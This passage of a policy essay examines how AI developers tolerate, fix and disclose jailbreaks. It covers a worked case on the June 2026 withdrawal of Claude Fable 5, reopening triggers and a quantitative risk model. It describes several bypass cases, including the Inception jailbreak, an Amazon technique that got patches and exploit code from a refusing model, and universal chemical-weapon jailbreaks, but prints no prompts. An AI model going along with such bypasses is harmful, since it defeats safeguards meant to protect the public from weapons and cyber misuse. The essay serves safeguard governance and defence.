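| Amazon researchers' jailbreak of Fable 5, June 2026 | About two weeks | CAISI tested the new safeguards |
| Government testers' jailbreaks of Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 | Not published | The testers had continuing access |
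| UK AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Not published | UK AISI couldn't verify the final version |
| UK AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, reported July 2026 | Before release, exact time not published | UK AISI expected to find similar ones |
| "Inception" jailbreak of Claude | Anthropic marked it resolved | A researcher says it still works |

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) combined ordinary software flaws with a way of hijacking OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, in an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed it within one business day. This is the fastest fix but the least relevant, because the attack involved an outsider hijacking someone else's agent, and programmers can correct an ordinary software flaw more directly than a model's judgment.

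Anthropic's two weeks are a better guide to how quickly a developer can address a misuse jailbreak when a government is waiting. They also fit the company's 2025 aim of days to weeks, though a jailbreak that no official has noticed may take longer to address.

The Inception case is a reason to use the word "resolved" carefully. In March 2025, Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has coordinated the repair of software flaws since 1988, began notifying AI developers of two jailbreaks. Each worked on several companies' services with almost the same wording, and the one called Inception affected eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. CERT/CC published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) 50 days after the first notices. It rated each jailbreak as low severity but considered them more worrying because they affected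 so many systems. It also reported that various developers had changed their services to prevent the jailbreak.

According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek summary of an IEEE Spectrum article, a researcher who had worked with CERT/CC later tried Inception on Claude again and found that the same prompts still worked, although Anthropic had marked the jailbreak as resolved. He says the company did not answer his emails. This is one person's account. His group had used its jailbreaks to get instructions for petrol bombs and methamphetamine, which matter less to Anthropic than biological weapons, but also advice on enriching uranium, which is harder to dismiss.

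Anthropic may have fixed Inception on one model and let it return on a later one, or it may have decided that the jailbreak wasn't worth fixing. Either way, calling it "resolved" was misleading. A developer could avoid this by recording the model version on which it tested each fix and marking as "open" any jailbreak it has decided to accept. Reviewers of the next model would then know to retest the old prompts.

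Slow fixes matter because attackers are also looking for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so they can use models to troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks.

### Deadlines in software security

Software companies face deadlines that AI developers mostly don't. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. CERT/CC's usual limit is 45 days. In a 2021 directive, the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies two weeks by default to repair most newly listed flaws that attackers were already exploiting.

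No leading AI developer appears to have published a comparable deadline for jailbreaks. The public rules of Anthropic's biology bounty set no deadline for answering a report or fixing the problem. OpenAI has promised to mitigate reported jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 but hasn't said by when. Anthropic has committed to start preliminary mitigation immediately for the most severe class of jailbreaks only, and that commitment sets no deadline for making the jailbreak stop working.

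Some of the software deadlines wouldn't suit jailbreaks well. CISA's rule is for agencies that have to install a patch on their own machines, which a classifier update doesn't require. Judging by Anthropic's two weeks, 90 days would be more than enough to block a single technique, but it might be too short when a developer has to redesign its safeguards.

A deadline for fixing jailbreaks would also need a definition of "fixed". A software patch usually removes the flaw, whereas a new classifier only lowers the share of attempts that succeed. A workable rule might require the success rate to fall below a stated level over a stated number of attempts, using both the original prompt and reworded versions. Otherwise, a developer could meet the deadline by blocking only the original wording.

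Publishing at the end of the period carries risks in both fields. Project Zero's deadline works because companies know the details will become public, but a working universal jailbreak may need no technical skill to copy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that researchers describe their work only in general terms after the fix or a reasonable period, and keep the full prompts and harmful answers confidential. A general description would still put pressure on the developer while telling attackers less.

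### Where researchers can report a jailbreak

A developer can't fix a jailbreak it doesn't know about. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. They also found that both companies require researchers to apply, be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement to use the routes for jailbreaks involving biological and other mass-casualty weapons.

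Under Anthropic's agreement, participants may not disclose a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after it is resolved. The company grades reports with an internal rubric and has sole discretion over which ones it pays for. Participants get free access to a test version of Anthropic's latest model and classifiers, and they can report at any time.

OpenAI's bounty for GPT-5.5 was narrower. According to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026), OpenAI offered $25,000 for one prompt that got past the safeguards on all five biology questions. Testing ran from 28 April to 27 July 2026 and covered only the desktop version of Codex, the company's coding tool.

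These confidentiality terms make it harder for outsiders to judge a tolerated jailbreak. The finder can't warn the public that it still works, or that it has started working again on a new model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also think it is unclear whether a finder may tell a second developer whose model has the same weakness. If the terms forbid this, the second developer may be leaving the jailbreak open without knowing it.

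Anthropic already manages with looser terms in its programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can report a jailbreak without a confidentiality agreement, inform other affected companies and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is more open than the biology programme because the government put pressure on Anthropic over Fable 5, not because the risks differ. Another possible explanation is that a leaked software exploit loses value once defenders patch the flaw, while leaked instructions for a biological weapon may stay dangerous for decades. That would justify keeping the harmful answers secret, but not banning people from mentioning that a resolved jailbreak existed.

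Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. SpaceXAI refers people to an email address instead. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response. In July 2026, FAR.AI found universal chemical jailbreaks for the company's Grok 4.5. These may be unrelated to his, but they make it unlikely that the company had solved the general problem by then.

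Google relies on the feedback buttons in its products. A user can mark an answer as unsafe or fill in a form for reporting unlawful content. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried both and found nowhere to describe how an answer was obtained. Marking an answer as unsafe brought no acknowledgement, and the form carried a warning that Google might take no action. A button is adequate for flagging one bad answer, but a universal jailbreak is a fault in the system, and the person reporting it needs to be able to explain how it works.

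### The developers' side

Google argues that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool because fixing these problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks with a few examples. Anthropic's experience with the government testers supports both positions, since it could patch some jailbreaks individually but had to rebuild its safeguards to fix another. Google's argument is a fair reason not to promise a quick fix for everything, but it isn't a reason to leave a researcher with a serious finding nowhere to send it.

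Developers also have practical reasons for strict terms. Confidentiality protects the public while a jailbreak still works, and keeping the test questions secret stops people from tailoring a prompt to those questions alone. Open channels bring in many reports that lead to no fix, as most of Google's early ones did. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept the need for confidentiality before a fix, but object mainly to terms with no end date and to developers grading their own failures.

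Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suspect that companies leave some reports unanswered for legal reasons, though they have no direct evidence that this happened in any particular case. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting its models' risks because the records could later help someone sue it for negligence. Understaffing would also leave reports unanswered, and a researcher can't tell which is the cause. This may encourage some researchers to publish on social media instead.

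Their longer-term proposal is an independent body, modelled on CERT/CC, that would take reports all year, grade them by a common standard, notify every affected developer at once and publish how long each model's fixes took. Part of this already exists, because the reporting tool FLARE-AI can send reports to CERT/CC. But the Inception case suggests that coordination alone won't be enough. Of the seven companies whose responses CERT/CC listed, only DeepSeek had sent a statement, in which it called the problem a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural flaw. A new body would need developers to commit in advance to answering it, or a law requiring them to.

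Developers can already share jailbreaks privately with one another. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to publish how much its members use the agreement.

### Models that nobody can patch

Almost all these remedies require the model to run on the developer's computers, so they can't be applied to weights that people have already downloaded. Classifiers, monitoring and account bans are separate from the weights, so a person who runs the model at home can leave them out. The refusal training comes with the weights, but users can remove it by training the model further, so many attackers won't need a jailbreak.

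Companies that offer an open-weight model as an online service can still add classifiers and ban accounts. These measures are worthwhile because many attackers lack the equipment or skill to run a large model themselves, but they don't stop attackers who have both.

The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to decide before release, and should ask whether the model would be tolerable with no safeguards and no prospect of a fix. This is a stricter test than for a hosted model, where the developer can ask whether a known jailbreak is tolerable for the few weeks a fix would take. A large jailbreak tax shouldn't reassure the developer of an open-weight model, because an attacker can remove the model's refusals instead of using the jailbreak that makes its answers worse.

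The developer also has to allow for other people later getting more out of the same weights through better agent software, further training or cleverer prompts. A model that falls just short of a capability threshold in the developer's tests might cross it a year after release, when the developer can no longer do anything about it. As a precaution, the developer can offer the model only as a hosted service at first and use that time to measure what it can do without safeguards. The developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that an attacker has less to recover.

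Mcmurchie (2026), in *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, argues that today's best models will be trivial to jailbreak by 2035, while the biological help they can give will be just as deadly. This is too pessimistic about hosted models, because a company can retire an old model or put a newer classifier in front of it. The problem is serious for open-weight models of similar ability, which he expects to appear later. Help with cyberattacks may become less useful as defenders fix the flaws a model knows about. Biological knowledge goes out of date more slowly, so a developer should be more reluctant to publish the weights of a model that can help make a biological weapon than those of one that can find today's software flaws.

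## A worked case: the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Withdrawing a model is the most drastic remedy for a jailbreak, and Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 three days after releasing it. The company thought the jailbreak was too minor to justify taking the model offline, but US officials thought it endangered national security. They disagreed partly because Anthropic was judging the model's output so far, while officials were worried about what it might produce next.

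### Three days online

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and officials had not objected. Both Anthropic and the government had reason to expect jailbreaks. Anthropic warned at launch that it probably couldn't prevent them all, and its documentation for the model described a jailbreak that UK AISI had developed within hours.

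Pliny the Liberator made the first public claim of a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company rejected the claim, saying that some of the published answers did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic added that talking a model out of its refusals doesn't switch off the classifiers, which run separately. Outsiders can check whether an answer is public knowledge, but they have to rely on Anthropic's account of which model wrote it.

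Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, were testing Fable 5 the same week. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak it had found. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's.

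A person familiar with Amazon's side gave a different account in POLITICO's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), saying the company was answering a government request for feedback. Amazon's spokesperson confirmed neither account, saying only that "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks" and that Amazon keeps such discussions private. According to Axios, at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

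### The directive of 12 June

White House officials asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the findings. The agency replied that it believed someone could remove Fable 5's guardrails, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026).

The two sides describe the next few hours differently. A senior White House official told POLITICO that the administration had begged Anthropic for hours to cooperate. A person close to Anthropic said officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and shared no details of the threat. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued on the calls that a specific bypass was less dangerous than a broad one. The official said Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing anything.

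The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. It required a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, whether abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's staff. The company couldn't tell its users' nationalities, so it cut off access for everyone by about 10 p.m.

The department had never used export controls this way. For years it had advised companies that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code, is not an export, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A customer with employees in Canada soon sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

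Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that it had received only verbal evidence of one potential narrow jailbreak. It had also reviewed a report it believed was behind the directive. It warned that withdrawing models over such findings would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

### Nineteen days offline

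Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by that Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company's efforts had "yielded significant progress", as The Next Web's *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a small group* (2026) reports. Fable 5 stayed offline, but Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to certain trusted partners, which Anthropic described as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

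The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the new safety classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The company says the classifier also interrupts harmless coding more often.

Other developers lost some control over their launches, but the halt that Anthropic had feared didn't happen. On 26 June, OpenAI released its next models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request.

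### What Amazon's researchers got from the model

Katie Moussouris, a vulnerability disclosure specialist whom Anthropic asked to review Amazon's unpublished report, has given the most detailed account of it. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by her company, Luta Security, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but the researchers got it to produce patches. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the patches.

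Moussouris considers this the everyday work of defending software and denies that it was a bypass. Anthropic calls it a bypass but says it reached only into the safety margin. The company also reported that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic's strongest evidence is its comparison with other models. Weaker models found the same flaws, and all eight that Anthropic tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. An attacker with access to any of them would have gained almost nothing from that demonstration, which would score zero for capability gain on Anthropic's draft severity scale.

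Kahn (2026), in Fortune, objects to calling the work purely defensive. A model has to find a flaw before repairing it, so an attacker could use the same process to look for flaws in someone else's code. That's true, but it applies equally to the other models that can find these flaws, and attackers could use those without a bypass.

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, and about 100 security professionals eventually signed it. They wrote that several American and Chinese models could review code in much the same way. But Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report, so the letter is better evidence of what defenders need than of what Amazon found. She did her own review at Anthropic's request, though she also serves on an advisory committee to the Commerce Department, which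 issued the directive.

### What the bypass might have reached

An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, which Anthropic says finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. On that view, it doesn't matter that GPT-5.5 can find the same minor flaws, because the danger is that a technique that gets past the safeguards for an easy task might also get past them for a hard one.

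Anthropic's comparison couldn't rule this out. When every model passes a test, the test can't show how much more the best one could do. Weaker models could also complete Amazon's tasks, so the results showed that this particular output was harmless but gave little evidence about whether the same bypass would work on a task that only Mythos could complete.

There was some evidence that it wouldn't. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos says that only the Mythos models, which were restricted to vetted users, could turn such demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks, and that Amazon did not claim to have made Fable 5 search a whole operating system for flaws. After two weeks of review, Anthropic concluded that the technique had not exposed any capability unique to Mythos. But it did not publish test results on harder tasks, so outsiders can't check how thorough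 the review was.

Administration officials made their most serious claim in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, where they said Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. If true, that would have been far worse than what Moussouris described and good grounds for urgent action, but nobody appears to have published evidence for it. The NSA's answer is ambiguous. The agency may have meant that Amazon's technique could remove the guardrails, or only that some technique could, which was probably true of every leading model.

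The government's clearest on-the-record statement came in July from Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he told a House committee, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the directive was based on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model, and he named CAISI, the department's AI testing centre, as the place where such assessments happen. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards it had just treated as inadequate, though they could still have been worried about one serious gap.

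The directive's scope suggests that officials had worries beyond the jailbreak. A bypass of Fable 5's safeguards is no reason to take Mythos 5 away from vetted partners, who already had a version with fewer safeguards. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration had threatened Anthropic with export controls weeks earlier because a foreign organisation that officials linked to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the company had revoked that access. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, add that the NSA was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Because the jailbreak may have been only the final trigger, the directive is a poor guide to how severe a jailbreak has to be before a government intervenes.

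### What a day of testing could have settled

The evidence available on 12 June was much thinner than what came later.

| Question | Evidence on 12 June | Later evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can other models find the same flaws? | Anthropic said other public models could | On 30 June, Anthropic named three weaker ones |
| Can other models write the exploit demonstration? | No public test results | On 30 June, Anthropic said all eight it tried could |
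| Does the bypass work on harder tasks? | Anthropic called it narrow, while the NSA reportedly thought someone could strip the guardrails | On 30 June, Anthropic said it had exposed no unique Mythos capability |
| Can Anthropic block the technique? | No tested fix | By 30 June, a new classifier blocked it in over 99% of cases |
| What had the other five companies found? | Officials had heard from them but gave no details | No details appear to be public |

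The first two questions could be answered quickly. Anthropic had already tried at least one other model on the flaws by that evening, and asking eight models to reproduce one demonstration probably takes a few hours. Showing that other models could reproduce it would have made the output look less alarming, but wouldn't have shown what else the bypass could reach.

To settle that, testers needed tasks that an unguarded Mythos 5 could complete and Opus 4.8 could not. They could then have tried the bypass on Fable 5 for each task and counted how often it worked. Anthropic now describes a suitable test in the system card for Fable 5.1. An AI model that never refuses plays the attacker. It can call the guarded model up to 400 times and is told each time whether the safeguards blocked it. It must achieve a concrete goal inside a sealed practice system, and a program checks whether it succeeded.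 Another test described there limits each attempt at writing an exploit to two or six hours. Testers could run dozens of such attempts at once within a day, although choosing suitable tasks might take longer if nobody had prepared them.

A bypass that worked on only one hard task in twenty would succeed at least once in 60 such tasks about 95% of the time, so failure on all 60 would have given officials good evidence that it was narrow. Anthropic could also have searched for anyone else using the technique, because it required customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks, and the model had been out for only three days.

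The choice on 12 June can be written as a simple inequality. Suspending the model is worthwhile as long as:

p × H > C

Here p is the chance that the bypass reaches capabilities other models lack, H is the expected damage from a day of misuse if it does, and C is the loss from a day offline. Suppose H is a hundred times C. Suspension then makes sense while p is above 1%, so an official who put p at 10% would want the model offline. If the bypass then failed on all 60 hard tasks, p would fall to about 0.5%, and the model should come back. These numbers are invented, and someone who thought H was a thousand times C would want a larger test before restoring the model. But the calculation shows how test results could make it wrong to keep a model offline on Monday even if a cautious official was right to suspend it on Friday.

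C was not small. Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had access to the model, and that about 200 firms had been using Mythos to find and fix flaws in their own software. Users abroad lost access because of a decision their governments had no part in. In *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, Bracy quotes Al Carns, a British member of parliament, as saying that hospitals in his country had been piloting the model.

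On this evidence, Anthropic was probably right about the jailbreak's severity, but it hadn't yet shown that the bypass was narrow. Suspending Fable 5 for a day or two, tied to a test with an agreed pass mark, would have been defensible, but the 90-minute deadline left no time for such a test. If, as Anthropic says, officials withheld the details of the threat, they also made testing harder. The directive specified no result that would bring the model back.

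Anthropic could have handled the day better too. It had Amazon's report and an unguarded version of the same model, so it was better placed than anyone to test the bypass on hard tasks. It could have offered to start testing that evening and to send more kinds of security-related requests to Opus 4.8 in the meantime. That would have annoyed programmers but left the model available for everything else. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's initial position was that the issue wasn't real and that it would do nothing. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem.

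### What became allowed by September

Moussouris had written that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. She was right about the second point, since the June classifier blocked more harmless coding. The 99% figure shows that Anthropic could at least block the specific technique, but the company gave no comparable figure for variations on it.

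In July, Anthropic published a list of the uses its classifiers were meant to block. The company classed fixing simple or already identified flaws as benign, which meant the classifiers should allow it. It classed finding flaws that other models can find as low-risk dual use, the next category up, much of which it blocked only as a precaution. Most of what Moussouris described fits these two categories. If Anthropic had published the list at launch, officials could have used a standard written before the dispute to check the company's claim that the bypass was minor.

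The company expanded this help on 21 August by letting customers on its Enterprise plan scan their own code with Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that these customers receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but can't prompt the model directly, so they can't ask it for an exploit.

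Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September, 81 days after the directive. It lets any user look for vulnerabilities in source code, although its underlying model is better at writing exploits than Fable 5's. Its classifiers also interrupt defensive coding less often than Fable 5's did. It still blocks users from developing exploits or looking for flaws in compiled programs.

Within three months, Anthropic therefore permitted as ordinary use some of what Amazon's researchers had needed a bypass to get. It is unclear whether the exploit demonstration would also be permitted. Anthropic allows Fable 5.1 to write an input that demonstrates a known flaw but not a working exploit, and its public description of Amazon's example doesn't specify which of these it was.

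The change supports Anthropic's view that finding those flaws was low-risk. But Anthropic made both judgements and had a commercial interest in blocking fewer requests, so the change isn't independent confirmation. It also doesn't show that officials were wrong to worry on 12 June. They feared the bypass would lead to advanced exploits, which Fable 5.1 still blocks. By September, Anthropic also had retrained classifiers and nearly three more months of experience with how people used and attacked these models.

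The change makes the June fix harder to justify. For two months, programmers faced extra interruptions from a classifier meant to block something that Anthropic had called routine defensive work from the start and soon allowed for everyone. Adding the classifier may have been a reasonable way to get Fable 5 back online, but there's little evidence that it made anyone safer.

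## Setting the evidence that ends toleration

In June 2026, neither Anthropic nor the US government had published a test for when a jailbreak of Fable 5 would be serious enough to take the model offline. They had to argue about it within hours, while the public was using the model. A developer can prepare for such a dispute by writing down, for each jailbreak it leaves open, what evidence would make that jailbreak unacceptable.

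### What the decision should record

UK AISI recommends that developers begin safeguard testing by stating what the safeguards have to achieve. A developer that decides to tolerate a jailbreak needs to record this too, along with the assumptions that make the jailbreak acceptable. The table uses an invented case to show what that record might contain.

| Entry | Invented example |
| --- | --- |
| Jailbreak | A narrow technique, reported privately, that gets the model to write exploits for published flaws |
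| Model and safeguards | Model A with the March classifier, in the chat product only |
| What an attacker gains | Works on 3 of 40 test tasks, all of which a public model completes without a jailbreak |
| Assumptions | The technique is still private, monitoring catches repeated use, and Model A can't carry out a whole attack |
| Cost of a fix | The best available classifier blocks 1 in 300 harmless coding requests |
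| Events that reopen the decision | A new model, a new tool for Model A, a public post, a confirmed misuse, or success on 6 of 40 tasks |
| Decision and expiry | Decided 3 March, expires 1 June |
| Who can extend it | The head of safeguards, together with someone outside the product team |

Each assumption needs an event that would show it to be false. If the developer assumes that the technique is private, someone has to monitor the forums where it might appear. The numerical limit can produce false alarms. If the jailbreak's true success rate stayed at 3 in 40, a retest of 40 attempts would still reach 6 successes about 8% of the time by chance, but the only consequence would be another review.

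The expiry date is there in case people miss evidence that should end toleration. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and each report would be a convenient time to review its open jailbreaks. For cyber jailbreaks, three months is safer than six. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as UK AISI estimated in February 2026, it grows by a factor of about 1.6 in three months and 2.4 in six.

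Parts of this already exist. Anthropic acknowledged in its ASL-3 report that the effectiveness of its safeguards might change, and planned to keep checking whether the report's key points still held. OpenAI's governance framework requires the company to record when its reasons for accepting a risk might stop applying. But a company can do both for a model as a whole without checking whether a particular jailbreak is still harmless.

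### Events that should reopen the decision

| Event | Evidence | First response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A stronger model behind the same safeguards | The old prompts work, and the jailbroken model completes more of the test tasks | Decide again before release |
| A capability threshold | The developer can no longer rule out that the model has reached it | Treat the old decision as void |
| More help for attackers | People or agents using the jailbreak finish tasks that they can't finish with the baseline tools | Recalculate how long it can stay open |
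| The technique becomes public or cheap | A working prompt appears online or for sale, or ordinary testers find one within hours | Start the fix |
| Real misuse | Logs or outside reports show an attacker using it | Ban the accounts, restrict the behaviour and start the fix |
| Combination with another flaw or with agent tools | The jailbreak gets further alongside another one, or inside an agent that can run code | Assess the combination as a new jailbreak |
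| Loss of monitoring | Logs are missing, or the jailbreak also fools the monitor | Restore monitoring or close the jailbreak |
| A cheaper fix | A new classifier blocks it with few false positives, or a competitor already blocks it | Fix it |

A stronger model is the easiest of these events to foresee, because the developer chooses the release date. It is also likely to make a tolerated jailbreak more dangerous, since stronger Claude models kept more of their ability when jailbroken. Refining a jailbreak doesn't necessarily make the answers worse, either. The strongest attack that Zhu and colleagues tested got 92% to 100% of harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's classifier, depending on the model, and the versions that evaded the classifier best didn't degrade the answers more than other versions did.

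Outsiders can get some warning from public tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single attack attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both measured in November 2026. A jump in this figure from one release to the next would be good reason to ask the developer about its open jailbreaks. Public tests can't replace running the recorded prompts, because a model may resist most attacks and still be vulnerable to the one its developer decided to tolerate.

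*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes an inability safety case, which relies on the model being too weak to do serious harm, from one that relies on safeguards. Many decisions to tolerate a jailbreak rest on a small inability case. Once the developer can't rule out the dangerous ability, it can no longer rely on that case and has to show that something else stops the attacker. Waiting for proof that the model has crossed the capability threshold would be too late, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have acted in the past when they couldn't rule it out.

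The developer has to keep measuring the same quantity to detect new help for attackers. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) want developers to measure this uplift with human participants as standard practice. The record should name the comparison tools and the year, because measurements against different tools can't show whether uplift has risen. A severity score can also serve as a warning if assessors keep the method fixed, though that may be hard for now because the methods are still new. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system in November.

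A product launch can make a jailbreak more dangerous even if the model hasn't changed. A chatbot that explains an attack leaves the user to carry it out, whereas an agent with command-line access may carry it out itself. The developer should review which jailbreaks it tolerates whenever it gives a model new tools. Combinations of jailbreaks are harder to keep up with, since 20 open jailbreaks make 190 pairs. Timm and colleagues recommend that developers test combined attacks, and their automated method makes checking 190 pairs feasible.

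Monitoring can be absent for good reasons, such as a customer's need for confidentiality. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that combines automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention, under which Anthropic doesn't keep the customer's conversations. This is much better than no monitoring. But if the automated monitor misses a jailbreak, staff presumably have no stored conversations to search later, so a decision that relies on searching past conversations can't cover these customers.

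The event developers are most likely to overlook is the arrival of a fix with fewer drawbacks, because nothing bad happens to draw attention to it. Competitors may already use a defence that works, but the developer also needs to know how it affects harmless users. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores models higher for refusing harmful requests, including under common attacks, and for answering harmless ones. If a competitor's model of similar ability does well on both, "a fix would block too much" is a weak reason to keep tolerating the jailbreak.

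### From red-team effort to an estimate of risk

A developer can use a list of events to decide when to reassess a jailbreak, but not to estimate how much risk it poses. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes how a hypothetical developer could keep a running estimate of the risk. The developer sets a limit, T, on expected large-scale harm and has to argue that its model stays below that limit with safeguards in place. The example covers only novices who spend more than two weeks on an attempt, and it defines novices as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

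Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what such a person would need to ask. Red-teamers try to get the answers in any order, and the developer records how many requests each red-teamer has gotten the model to fulfill after each hour of work. Graders score each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer). Red-teamers keep their accounts when a real user would have been banned, but the developer adds the time they would have lost to the ban. A separate team estimates that time by trying to get past the identity checks.

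The developer combines these records into E(r), the time it takes to get past the safeguards for r requests. It then estimates the risk with a formula:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the expected damage from a successful one. f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. The integral is the average chance of success across attackers. The developer calculates the risk with and without the model available, and the difference is the risk that the model adds.

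Safeguards enter the calculation by making everything take longer:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

Q is the number of requests a novice can use in a day. Suppose Q is two and an attacker needs 100 answers, so the work takes 50 days with an unguarded model. If getting past the safeguards adds half a day per answer, the work takes 100 days. If 20% of attackers would persist for 50 days but only 4% for 100, the safeguards cut the number who get all 100 answers by a factor of five. A universal jailbreak removes almost all of the extra time, and with it almost all of this benefit.

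A developer could use the same formula to assess narrow jailbreaks. One that makes four of the 100 answers easy saves the attacker two days out of 100, which hardly matters. But 25 such jailbreaks, each covering a different four answers, would together save as much time as a universal one, and a developer that approves them one at a time would not notice the combined effect.

The developer follows three policies to turn the estimate into decisions. It releases the model only if the estimated risk is below T. It keeps red-teaming for as long as the model is available, and lets the testers search the internet and buy jailbreaks on the black market, as an attacker might. If the estimate is heading above T, the developer improves the safeguards or restricts access within a month. Clymer and colleagues say the one-month deadline is arbitrary, but they check it by simulating a universal jailbreak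 that suddenly defeats all the safeguards. In the simulation, the risk takes three months to exceed T because attackers need time to use the jailbreak. They also suggest practising the response before release.

The hypothetical developer also buys jailbreaks on the black market when their price falls below what a novice might spend, which is a useful definition of "cheap". Almost any novice could afford the universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI found for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI's lower limit on the cost is $14,200, so someone with nearly $30,000 might still be able to afford a jailbreak, though they would also need money for the rest of the attack.

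The method's main weakness is that nobody knows most of its inputs. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and the three months come from example values. They also warn that a developer that makes every guess pessimistic may be "crying wolf". The simulation assumes that a new jailbreak doesn't change how many people try, which seems doubtful if the jailbreak is famous. The method suits slow attacks. If a jailbroken model could help someone do great damage in a day or two, a one-month response would be useless, a problem Clymer and colleagues leave open.

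I still expect the method to improve most decisions, because the developer has to estimate how much harm a red-team result could lead to.

The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents its safety case as one possible path and expects developers to adapt it. No leading developer appears to have published a full safety case of this kind with its own numbers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which cites the safety case, extends the idea into a general method for building quantitative risk models. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* extends it to cyberattacks. It estimates separately how AI changes the number of attacks and their chance of success, so it can represent a jailbreak that attracts new attackers.

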